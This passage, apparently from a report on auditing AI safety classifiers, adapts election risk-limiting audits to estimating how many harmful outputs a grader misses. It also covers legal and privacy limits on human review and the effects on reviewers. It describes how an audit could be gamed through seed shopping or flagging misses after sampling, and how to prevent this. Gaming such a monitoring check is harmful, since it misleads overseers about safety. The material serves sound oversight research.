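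An audit of unflagged outputs resembles a comparison audit because the grader has already labeled each output harmless, and the reviewer looks for the rare cases where that label is wrong. Reviewing random outputs without using the grader's labels would be closer to a polling audit.

### Colorado's ballot comparisons

Colorado's legislature ordered risk-limiting audits in 2009, but CPR News (2022) reports that delays in developing the technology postponed the first one until November 2017. Fifty-six counties took part. Of the other eight, six had nothing on the ballot that year and two counted by hand, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado completes first risk-limiting audit ever* (2017). The state published results for two rounds of sampling, and Election Academy's *Colorado Successfully Completes Nation’s First Statewide Risk-Limiting Audit* (2017) reports that every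 participating county passed. The 2017 audit did not include a statewide contest. The first statewide contest to be audited was the 2018 race for attorney general.

Colorado has audited every statewide election since, and as of 2022 no audit had led to a full hand count. Verified Voting, a group that promotes paper ballots and audits, says all the counties that run audits now compare individual ballots with their machine records. The risk limit in 2022 was about 3%, which changes the 6 in the comparison formula to 7, so a contest with a ten-point margin needs about 70 matching ballots.

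The audits turn up discrepancies, which can occur when a machine misreads a ballot or when a person enters the wrong vote or pulls the wrong ballot. The 2024 audit went to a third round, and the Colorado Department of State's *2024 General Election Risk-limiting Audit Discrepancy Report* lists the county, contest and ballot number for each mismatch. The department says that no discrepancy has ever come from the voting system failing to work as intended. The department oversees the equipment it is judging, but outsiders can check the published list.

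In 2026 the audit again confirmed the results, and Colorado certified the election on November 27, with 2,738,648 ballots cast, according to KUNC's *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast* (2026).

*Risk-Limiting Audit Process* (2018), by the Denver Auditor's Office, found that the first audit also wasted staff time because the state's sampling method did not allow for Denver's 2017 ballots having more than one page. An AI developer could have the same problem if its log listed whole conversations but its reviewers judged single answers.

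### Georgia's full hand tally of 2020

In 2020, Georgia chose the presidential race for its audit and planned to check a sample of ballots. In the machine count, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 12,780 votes out of about 5 million, or 0.26%. At that margin, a ballot-polling audit would have required pulling almost 900,000 ballots individually from their batches. According to the Carter Center, which observed the audit, this would have been more work than counting every ballot. Officials in all 159 counties therefore counted every ballot by hand, in 41,881 batches, between November 11 and 19.

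Georgia's hand tally gave Biden 2,475,141 votes and Trump 2,462,857, according to the *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020) by VotingWorks, the non-profit that supplied the audit software. Biden's lead was 12,284 votes, 496 fewer than in the machine count, and the total number of votes differed between the two counts by about 0.1%. The margin changed by less than 0.05% in 103 counties and by no more than 0.73% in any county.

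Some of the differences came from mistakes in the original count. *Historic First Statewide Audit of Paper Ballots upholds Result of Presidential Race*, a state announcement republished by Sky 96.3, says several counties had failed to upload all their memory cards. The counties then uploaded the missing cards and corrected their results. A sample drawn only from the uploaded records could not have included the ballots on those cards.

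Hand counts also contain errors. VotingWorks, citing earlier research, expects hand and machine counts to differ by 1.0% to 1.5%, several times Biden's margin. Such errors could change the result only if they favored one candidate, and here they mostly cancelled out. But in a race decided by a few hundred votes, a single hand count might not be reliable enough to serve as the gold standard.

Georgia has since been able to use samples. It counts every ballot in each sampled batch and compares the total with the machine's, at a risk limit of 5%.

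| Election | Hand count | Differences from the machine count |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, secretary of state | 231,072 votes | three votes in the total |
| 2024, president | 442 batches | 61 batches differed |
| 2026, 20 contests | 600 batches, 1,050,204 ballots | about 0.02% of the votes checked |

All these audits confirmed the reported winners. The figures for 2022 come from 13WMAZ, those for 2024 from the Georgia Secretary of State's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024), and those for 2026 from Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026).

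The three-vote difference in 2022 understates the discrepancies between the counts, because opposite errors offset each other. The hand count found 21 more votes for the winner, Brad Raffensperger, and 18 fewer for his main opponent, which widened the margin between them by 39 votes. Raffensperger, who ran the election as secretary of state, had chosen his own race for the audit.

Counting by batch is convenient, but auditors must count many more ballots. The 600 batches in 2026 averaged 1,750 ballots each, and a mistake such as a missing memory card can affect a whole batch. Auditors therefore cannot treat the ballots in a batch as independent draws, and the same is true of the outputs in one conversation.

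### Doubts about the paper

A risk-limiting audit can show only that the paper ballots support the reported winner. If someone added, removed or replaced ballots before the audit, the sample and the full count would both reflect the fraud. The method of Waudby-Smith and colleagues requires a trustworthy paper record. Custody can also change long after an election. The FBI seized records of the 2020 election from Georgia's Fulton County in 2026, according to CBS News' *Fulton County election officials begin post-election review* (2026).

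Auditors need to check the records before sampling from them. In Fulton County, workers compare the number of physical ballots with the machine totals and investigate any difference. This comparison would reveal a missing box but not the exchange of one ballot for another, so auditors also need to check seals, storage logs and signatures. Election researchers call these checks a compliance audit.

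A hand tally can show how many ballots were marked for each candidate, but even with perfect custody of the ballots, it cannot show whether everyone who cast one was entitled to vote. NTD reported that the Trump campaign still contested the result after Georgia's hand tally.

A different objection concerns ballots marked by machine. Georgia's touch-screen machines print a list of the voter's choices and a QR code, and the scanner counts the code. Auditors who read the list can discover a disagreement between the two. But if the machine prints the wrong name in both places and the voter doesn't notice, the error becomes part of the gold standard and no audit can detect it.

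Georgia is replacing these machines, and CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026) reports that the 2026 election was the last to use them. Without the QR code, the scanner and the voter read the same marks, but voters still have to check them. Hand-marked ballots avoid the problem, though people sometimes mark them ambiguously. A separate audit of ballot images in 2026 found 204 discrepancies in 4.2 million ballots, only 14 of them on machine-printed ballots cast in person. The low count does not resolve the objection, because a misprinted ballot would match its own record.

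### Stark's general methods

Philip Stark, the statistician who invented risk-limiting audits, later showed in *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (2019) that many kinds of election can be audited by testing whether averages are above ½. He calls the approach SHANGRLA. In a contest between Alice and Bob, a ballot scores 1 if it is for Alice, 0 if it is for Bob and ½ if it has no valid vote. Alice won if and only if the average score across all ballots is above ½. Other voting systems need several sets of scores, and in a comparison audit the scores measure the machine's errors instead of the votes. The auditor confirms the result only after rejecting, for every set, the hypothesis that its average is ½ or less.

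The auditor can use the full 5% for each list. If the reported winner is wrong, at least one of the claims is true, and the chance of rejecting that claim is at most 5%. Likewise, a developer that wants to certify that all ten of its products meet a limit can test each at 5%, as long as it certifies them only if all ten pass.

BRAVO, the polling method described above, sets its multipliers from the reported result. If the report gives Alice 60%, the multipliers are 1.2 and 0.8. If she really won with 52%, 100 ballots in that proportion would cut the evidence by about 70%, and the audit would probably end in a full count even though the reported winner was right. *ALPHA* (2022) addresses this weakness by adjusting the multipliers during the audit, using only the ballots already read. Stark reports that in some examples where the reported shares are wrong but the winner is right, ALPHA needs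 samples five orders of magnitude smaller than BRAVO does. It also allows stratified sampling and sampling without replacement.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues turn the same tests into confidence sequences. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every ballot, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. So the auditors can check the interval at any time, stop when it excludes a loss for Alice, or keep sampling for extra assurance.

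### A sequential audit of unflagged outputs

In the running example, the grader caught 800 failures, and the developer wants to show that it missed fewer than 200 among the 999,000 unflagged outputs. The claim to reject is that the elusion rate is at least 0.02%. The evidence is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the audit's results would be at some lower rate with how probable they would be at 0.02%. Suppose the developer uses a quarter of the limit, 0.005%, as the lower rate:

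- a clean audit multiplies the evidence by 0.99995 ÷ 0.9998, or about 1.00015
- a find multiplies it by 0.005 ÷ 0.02, or 0.25

The average multiplier is 1 at an elusion rate of 0.02% and lower at any higher rate. The developer can therefore stop when the evidence reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of certifying a grader that missed 200 or more failures.

| Finds so far | Sequential audit can stop after | Fixed test allowing as many finds |
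|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 29,000 | 24,000 |
| 2 | 38,000 | 31,500 |
| 3 | 48,000 | 39,000 |

The fixed tests need fewer audits, but the developer must choose one row in advance. If it plans for 15,000 clean audits and finds a failure, the test is over. In the sequential audit, the developer can continue after finding a failure, but needs about 9,000 more clean audits. The sequential audit requires 5,000 more audits in the first row because it allows the developer to continue after a failure and to check the result after every audit.

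Checking the results repeatedly without correcting for it is risky. Suppose a developer recalculated the ordinary 95% bound after checking each output and stopped as soon as the bound fell to 200 missed failures. A grader that had missed 200 would pass about 11% of the time within the first 39,000 outputs checked, and more often if the audit continued.

The choice of lower rate affects how many reviews the audit needs but not its guarantee. If the rate is zero, 15,000 clean reviews are enough, but finding a single failure permanently reduces the evidence to zero. If the rate is half the limit, an audit that finds no failures takes 30,000 reviews, but each failure found adds only about 7,000. If the rate is a quarter of the limit, the sequential audit takes about 22,000 reviews on average when the grader missed ten failures and 37,000 when it missed 50. When the grader missed 100, the average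 is well over 100,000, because the failures found almost cancel the evidence from the clean reviews. An auditor could use ALPHA's approach to adjust the rate as the results come in.

The same test gives a simple confidence sequence if the auditor rejects each elusion rate once the evidence against it reaches 20. After *n* clean audits, the upper bound is about 4 ÷ *n*. This is looser than the 3 ÷ *n* from the rule of three, but it holds for all *n* simultaneously.

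### Proposals for AI systems

Several papers from 2026 apply this kind of sequential evidence to AI. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) covers testers who search for a model's weak spots, choosing each new case after seeing earlier results. It uses e-values, the general name for evidence that averages at most 1 when the claim under test is true. Testers can therefore choose cases and stop as they like while still controlling false alarms. But, as in *Deal Genius*, a targeted search cannot show how common failures are in the whole pool. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) covers auditors who follow several streams of data at once.

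The closest proposal to an audit of a grader is *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026). Several language models label every item, and people review some of the items. Every item starts with the same chance of human review. The method then uses the reviews to estimate where the models' labels are unreliable and adjusts those chances, while producing a confidence sequence for the quantity being estimated. This extends the adaptive sampling described earlier by letting auditors stop at any time, but it has the same difficulty when failures are very rare.

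### What elections have and AI developers lack

If sampling does not confirm the reported outcome, an election audit ends in a full count, which is seldom practical for a developer. Without the full count, the developer still has at most a 5% chance of certifying a bad grader, but it has no assurance of discovering the true number of misses. If it stops before reaching 20, it should report the latest bound. For example, if it had audited 60,000 outputs and found ten missed failures, the confidence sequence would give an upper bound of about 370 missed failures, so recall would be at least 68%.

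Elections also have a built-in threshold, since a candidate either won or did not. The limit of 200 missed failures has no comparable basis. A developer could make the audit easier by choosing a higher limit, since doubling the limit halves the number of clean audits required. A customer or regulator should set the limit, or at least see it before the audit starts.

The separation of powers is the hardest part of these audits to reproduce. In Colorado, teams from both parties examine the paper ballots, and the public can watch the random seed being generated. An AI developer often holds the outputs, the grader's labels and the seed, and also employs the reviewers. It could try thousands of seeds and keep the one whose sample contained the fewest suspicious outputs. It could also flag a missed failure after seeing it in the sample, so that the failure no longer counted as missed.

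Colorado's order of events would prevent both. The developer would first fix the list of outputs and labels and publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An outsider would roll the dice only after the hash was published. If the developer could not produce a sampled output, the auditor would follow *SOBA* and count it as a failure, and would then need about 9,000 more clean audits.

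A hash does not show whether the list was complete when the developer made it, so the auditor needs to compare the list with a separate count, such as the number of answers the developer billed for. Georgia's memory cards illustrate this need. Such checks can also be wrong. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) sets aside part of the risk limit for preliminary checks, including a search for duplicate ballot identifiers, and uses the rest to compare ballots. If an AI auditor reserved one percentage point of the 5% risk limit for checking the log, the sequential audit would need about 21,500 clean reviews instead of 20,000.

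## Legal limits on human review, and its effects on reviewers

Unlike election officials, who may read any randomly selected ballot, reviewers of AI outputs face limits on what they may read. Possessing some images is a crime, and developers have promised many customers that their conversations will stay private. Reading harmful material can also hurt reviewers.

### Child sexual abuse images

US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess or distribute child sexual abuse images. Section 2252A of the US Code covers computer-generated images indistinguishable from photographs of real children, and section 1466A covers obscene drawings and cartoons.

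The law offers a narrow defence to people who come across such images. According to Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020), the person must have had fewer than three items, promptly destroyed or reported them, and let nobody except law enforcement see them. GovInfo gives the same limit for section 1466A.

An audit could easily fall outside this defence. In the running example, a random sample of 15,000 unflagged outputs contains three missed failures on average. If all the grader's misses were illegal images, the sample would have a 58% chance of containing at least three. Showing the images to a second expert for rechecking would also forfeit the defence.

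Companies that host users' content are better protected. Section 2258A requires them to report any apparent child sexual abuse image they know of to the non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and to preserve the report's contents for a year. It does not require them to search for these images. Section 2258B protects them from most liability for reporting and preserving, but they must minimise the number of employees with access. A developer's own safety team can therefore report an image and count it among the failures found, but an outside expert hired to relabel the sample has no obvious equivalent protection.

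These US offences concern images, so they are a much smaller obstacle to auditing a text chatbot. UK law also covers some text, such as written advice on abusing children.

The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) confirms that creating, possessing or distributing AI-generated child sexual abuse images is already illegal in the UK. A realistic image counts as a "pseudo-photograph", and an obviously artificial one may count as a "prohibited image". Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* quotes a defence lawyer who says it may be unclear which offence applies to images that fall between the two.

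AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes creating or possessing this material as illegal "in all contexts", which leaves developers with indirect tests of their models. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes companies as "legally blocked" from testing or facing "significant legal risk". The memorandum's wording is more cautious and more accurate, since existing law has some defences, including one for investigating crime.

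Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to remove that risk. It lets ministers create a defence for people they authorise to test AI models. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees and make a breach of the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

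The section took effect on 29 June 2026, but it provides no defence until ministers make regulations and Parliament approves them. Ministers had apparently made none by late August.

Even then, the defence may not cover audits. The Act defines testing as finding out whether a technology was made to create prohibited material or could be used to create it. A tester can answer the second question with a single image, whereas an auditor wants to know how many images a grader missed among outputs that users have already received. The definition also includes activities "in connection with" testing, which an auditor might rely on, but the regulations would need to make that clear.

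Software can recognise some illegal images without anyone looking at them. Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* explains that platforms compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known images. A newly generated image has no fingerprint on file, so this method would miss it. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, also plans to require certain services to use automated tools to look for unknown material. Those tools are also graders, so someone would still have to measure what they miss.

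### Private conversations

Developers also restrict review by their own staff. The table compares three sets of rules published in 2025. Companies often revise these rules, so an auditor needs to check the version in force when users wrote the conversations.

| Service | How long the company keeps conversations | When people may read them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer accounts | up to 30 days after the user deletes them; up to five years if the user allows training; up to two years if flagged | if flagged for a possible violation, or if the user consents or sends feedback |
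| OpenAI, programming interface (API) | usually up to 30 days; not at all for customers with zero data retention | when authorised staff or contractors investigate suspected abuse |
| Google, Gemini app | up to three years for conversations that reviewers have seen | when Google selects them for human review |

Google's rules allow a random audit, but a rule that lets staff read only flagged conversations prevents one, because unflagged outputs have no chance of being sampled. Under such a rule, reviewers can measure the grader's precision but not its recall. A developer could add random quality checks to its list of reasons for reading a conversation, but it would have to tell users first.

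Under zero data retention, the grader can screen an output as it is produced, but no copy is kept for later review. If the customer agreed to an exception, the developer could still save a random sample of outputs at delivery for reviewers.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows some audits but restricts how developers handle personal data in them. A developer needs a legal basis for reading the data, must read no more than it needs and must delete the data when it no longer needs them. Many conversations mention health, religion or sex life. Article 9 prohibits using such data unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent, and a company's ordinary business interest does not qualify.

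The GDPR generally treats statistical work as compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data, provided there are safeguards. But Recital 162, which explains the term, excludes results used for decisions about a particular person. An auditor who only counts failures has a good claim to this treatment, but the claim is weaker if the auditor also suspends the users responsible. US law may also require that an illegal image be reported. The developer should decide before the audit how to handle what the auditor finds.

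### Weapons-related outputs

Anyone can lawfully read most outputs about weapons, but few people have the expertise to judge them. For example, a reviewer without training in microbiology may be unable to tell a working protocol from a plausible but incorrect one.

US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret no matter who wrote it, so only people with a security clearance can compare an output with the real facts. Even a cleared reviewer may reveal a secret by confirming that a detail is correct. To work around this, the US National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic indicators of concern that it could share, and Anthropic built a classifier from them in 2025. The classifier caught about 95% of harmful requests in a test on synthetic prompts, but this does not establish its recall on real conversations.

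Export controls restrict reviewers by nationality. Under US arms regulations, showing controlled technical data to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. A developer that audits outputs containing such data may need a licence, or a team of US citizens and permanent residents.

Specialists do not have to read the whole sample. If 1% of the 15,000 audited outputs concern pathogens, chemicals or nuclear physics, general reviewers could refer those 150 to specialists. The general reviewers should refer anything with a technical connection to these subjects, because any dangerous output they fail to recognise will not be counted.

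### What unreadable outputs do to the bound

Suppose reviewers cannot read 0.1% of the unflagged outputs in the running example. Those 999 outputs could all be harmless or all be failures. Economists call limits of this kind worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds after Charles Manski, who developed them around 1990:

- lowest number missed = lower bound for readable outputs
- highest number missed = upper bound for readable outputs + number of unreadable outputs

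After 15,000 clean audits of readable outputs, the grader could have missed at most 1,199 failures, with 200 in readable outputs and 999 in unreadable ones. The unreadable outputs add five times as many possible failures as the grader actually missed.

| Share of unflagged outputs that nobody can read | Unreadable outputs | Upper bound on missed failures | Lower bound on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
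| None | 0 | 200 | 80% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 300 | 73% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1,199 | 40% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 10,200 | 7% |

A larger audit barely helps, because even if reviewers read all 998,001 readable outputs and found no failures, the auditor could certify a recall of only 44%.

The table assumes that the developer knows exactly how many outputs are unreadable. If the developer learns the number only when reviewers try to open the outputs, the auditor can count each unreadable output in the sample as a find, as election auditors count a missing ballot against the reported winner. A sample of 15,000 would contain about 15 unreadable outputs. With 15 finds, the upper bound is about 1,540 missed failures, and recall is at least 34%.

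Assuming a maximum failure rate for the unreadable outputs can narrow the bound a great deal. The clean audit puts the failure rate among readable outputs at no more than 0.02%. If the rate among unreadable ones is at most 100 times higher, or 2%, they contain at most 20 failures and recall is at least 78%. If the rate is at most 1,000 times higher, or 20%, they contain at most 200 failures and recall is at least 67%.

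Whether such an assumption is reasonable depends on why nobody can read the outputs. A hospital that pays for zero data retention may produce few failures. Images that staff avoid opening because they look like child abuse could nearly all be failures. The auditor should report the worst-case bound next to the narrower one, and count the unread outputs separately for each reason.

The worst-case bound is sometimes too high to be useful. If a fifth of the unflagged outputs came from customers with zero data retention, the bound would exceed 199,000 missed failures. In that case, the developer would do better to publish recall for the outputs it stores and say how much of its traffic that figure leaves out.

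### Opt-in samples and second models

A developer could instead ask users for permission to read their conversations. People who use a chatbot to plan a crime are unlikely to agree, so the outputs in volunteers' conversations will tend to contain fewer failures than outputs overall.

Suppose users who opt in produce 5% of the outputs but only 1% of the failures. The grader catches eight of their failures and misses two. Reviewers read all 49,990 of these users' unflagged outputs and find both misses. Scaling up by the number of outputs gives an estimate of 40 missed failures across all users, but the true number is 200. Estimated recall is therefore 95%, while true recall is 80%. None of this error comes from sampling, so reading more of the volunteers' outputs would not correct it.

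The auditor can partly check for this bias without reading anyone else's conversations, because the grader labels everybody's. In this example, it flags volunteers' outputs about a fifth as often as other people's, which suggests that the two groups behave differently. It may be more reasonable to assume that the grader has the same recall in both groups. Applying the volunteers' ratio of two missed failures for every eight caught to the 800 caught overall gives 200 missed failures, which is the correct total. But this estimate rests on only two missed failures found in review, and it will be too low if the people who refuse are also better at wording requests so that the grader misses the resulting failures.

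Feedback and user reports are no substitute, because, as noted earlier, people who get the harmful answers they wanted seldom report them.

A second model can read conversations that staff cannot. *Clio* (Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) describes a system in which a language model summarises conversations and sorts them into groups, so that analysts see the groups and not the conversations. Anthropic compared the groups with the labels from its existing safety classifiers and found harmful requests that the classifiers had missed, including some for translations. This comparison can reveal kinds of failure, but it doesn't give a miss rate.

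Suppose a second model reads all 999 outputs that human reviewers cannot read, and flags none. If it catches 90% of failures and its errors are independent of one another, it would have less than a 5% chance of missing two or more failures, so the outputs probably contain at most one. If it catches only half, the limit is four. Both limits are far below the 999 failures that would be possible without this check.

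The weak point is independence. If every failure is of a kind the model never recognises, it will flag none of them, however many there are. The developer also cannot measure the model's recall on outputs that nobody is allowed to read, and has to assume that it is as high there as elsewhere. The two AI judges described earlier, which used the same underlying model, both missed the same 18 of 127 harms. A model from another family might share fewer misses.

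Some legal problems remain even when a model replaces the human reviewer. A company that stores an illegal image possesses it whether or not a person looks at it, and running a model on personal data is still processing under the GDPR.

### Evidence on moderators' mental health

Most research on people who read harmful material concerns social media moderators. In *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (2024), Spence and colleagues surveyed about 200 moderators with standard questionnaires. More than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Moderators who more often saw distressing content had more distress and more secondary trauma, the symptoms people can develop from exposure to other people's suffering.

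One would expect that pattern if the work causes the harm, but the survey measured everyone only once. Moderators who were already distressed may have remembered more of what they saw. Those who had left the job because of distress were probably missing from the survey, which would make the work seem safer than it is.

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator in Nairobi, sued Meta and its contractor Sama in 2022. The next year, more than 180 other moderators brought a separate case over their dismissal. In connection with that case, a psychiatrist assessed 144 moderators who had volunteered, and 81% had severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), according to reports published in December 2024. The figure is too high to ignore, but it cannot be applied to moderators in general because the moderators assessed had a financial interest in the outcome and there was no comparison group.

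Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024, which allowed the cases to proceed. The ruling did not decide whether the work had caused the moderators' illnesses.

Facebook settled a similar case in the United States in 2020. Selena Scola, a former moderator in California, had sued in 2018, saying the work gave her PTSD. Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to about 11,250 current and former moderators in four states, an average of roughly $4,600 each before legal fees. Each would receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim more. Facebook also agreed to provide counselling and to show moderators videos in black and white with the sound off by default. It did not admit wrongdoing, so the settlement is not evidence of how often moderators become ill.

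Text can distress reviewers too. *Time* reported in 2023 that Sama employees in Kenya had labeled passages about sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could train a safety classifier. Workers told the magazine that they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and one described recurring visions afterwards. Sama said the number was 70.

### Blurring, greyscale and rotation

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) tested ways to make images less upsetting to review. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, they measured the mood, speed and accuracy of professional reviewers doing their normal work at Google, before and after a change to the display. Greyscale images significantly improved the emotional effect of the work. Fully blurred images were difficult to review.

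In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) tested letting people control the blur on images. They hired workers online to compare six designs, some of which revealed part of the image when the worker pointed at it or clicked. The interactive designs reduced the emotional impact on workers without making them slower or less accurate.

Both studies measured how people felt over a short period, so they do not show that greyscale or blurring prevents PTSD in someone who does the work for years. An auditor also needs to be more accurate than a moderator, since one overlooked failure can change the estimate by a third. Greyscale and blurring don't help much with text, although a reviewer could read a short summary first and open the full output only if necessary.

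Rotating reviewers between tasks spreads exposure among more people but does not reduce the total. If ten reviewers share 800 failures equally, each sees 80. Spreading exposure reduces total harm only if harm rises more steeply than exposure, for example because most people can cope with a little. Rotation also gives reviewers breaks, but the developer has to train more people to apply the same standard.

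### How much harm an audit exposes reviewers to

A random audit of unflagged outputs is mild compared with this work. The table uses the running example, with two minutes of review per output. The last two rows are the 10,000-output audits from the section on classifier scores.

| Task | Outputs read | Hours | Failures seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all flagged outputs | 1,000 | 33 | 800 |
| Audit random unflagged outputs | 15,000 | 500 | 3 |
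| Audit by score, with the most efficient split | 10,000 | 333 | 24 |
| Audit everything near the threshold, plus 1,000 others | 10,000 | 333 | 150 |

Someone who confirms flags sees about 24 failures an hour, while someone who audits a random sample of unflagged outputs would work for about a month to see one. Sampling by score raises auditors' exposure because it is meant to find more failures with fewer reviews. A developer worried about its reviewers should therefore start with the people who read flagged outputs.

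These counts do not measure severity. One video of a killing may be worse for a reviewer than hundreds of rude answers. Auditors who review random samples also cannot prepare themselves, because the failure appears after thousands of harmless outputs.

### Vigilance when failures are rare

Long runs of harmless outputs spare reviewers distress but make them more likely to miss failures. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a simplified version of airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in 100 did.

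Experts make the same mistake. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same images in a laboratory, knowing that about half showed cancer. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

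Not every study has found the effect. In an experiment by David Gur and colleagues (2003), radiologists distinguished abnormal chest images from normal ones about equally well whether 2% or 28% of the images were abnormal. This result is compatible with the others if rarity mainly makes people more reluctant to report something, because Gur's measure of accuracy did not depend on how readily the radiologists reported an abnormality. In an audit, that reluctance would still lower the number of failures reviewers report.

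Missed failures are rarer still, at 0.02% of unflagged outputs. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analysed data from a phone game in which players search luggage for forbidden objects. Players found 92% of objects that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. The players were amateurs and had little at stake, so trained reviewers should do better.

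Reading an answer also differs from searching a picture. The closest evidence comes from an email-sorting study, *Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018). Participants were worse at spotting malicious messages when these made up 1% of the total than when they made up 20%.

If reviewers miss 30% of failures, 15,000 audits that find no failures put the upper limit on the number the grader missed at about 286 instead of 200, and the auditor can certify a recall of only 74%. If reviewers recognised only 27% of failures, as the game's players did, the upper limit would be about 740 and recall would be at least 52%.

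Airports address the problem by projecting false images of weapons into real luggage scans. An auditor could likewise plant known failures in the sample, but this would expose reviewers to more of them. About 150 planted failures would raise the share of failures to 1%, but volunteers still missed 30% of tools when they were that rare. About 1,700 would raise it to 10%, and auditors would then see twice as many failures as the people who review flagged outputs.

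A cheaper solution is to shuffle the 1,000 flagged outputs, which already need review, in with the 15,000 unflagged ones. About 5% of the combined set are failures. Reviewers still see 803 failures in total, but at about 1.5 an hour instead of the 24 an hour they would see when reviewing the flagged outputs separately. They also cannot tell which outputs the grader flagged, so the developer gets a blinded audit at no extra cost. Reviewers who see more failures may become quicker to report harmless outputs as failures, so a second expert should still recheck the outputs they report.
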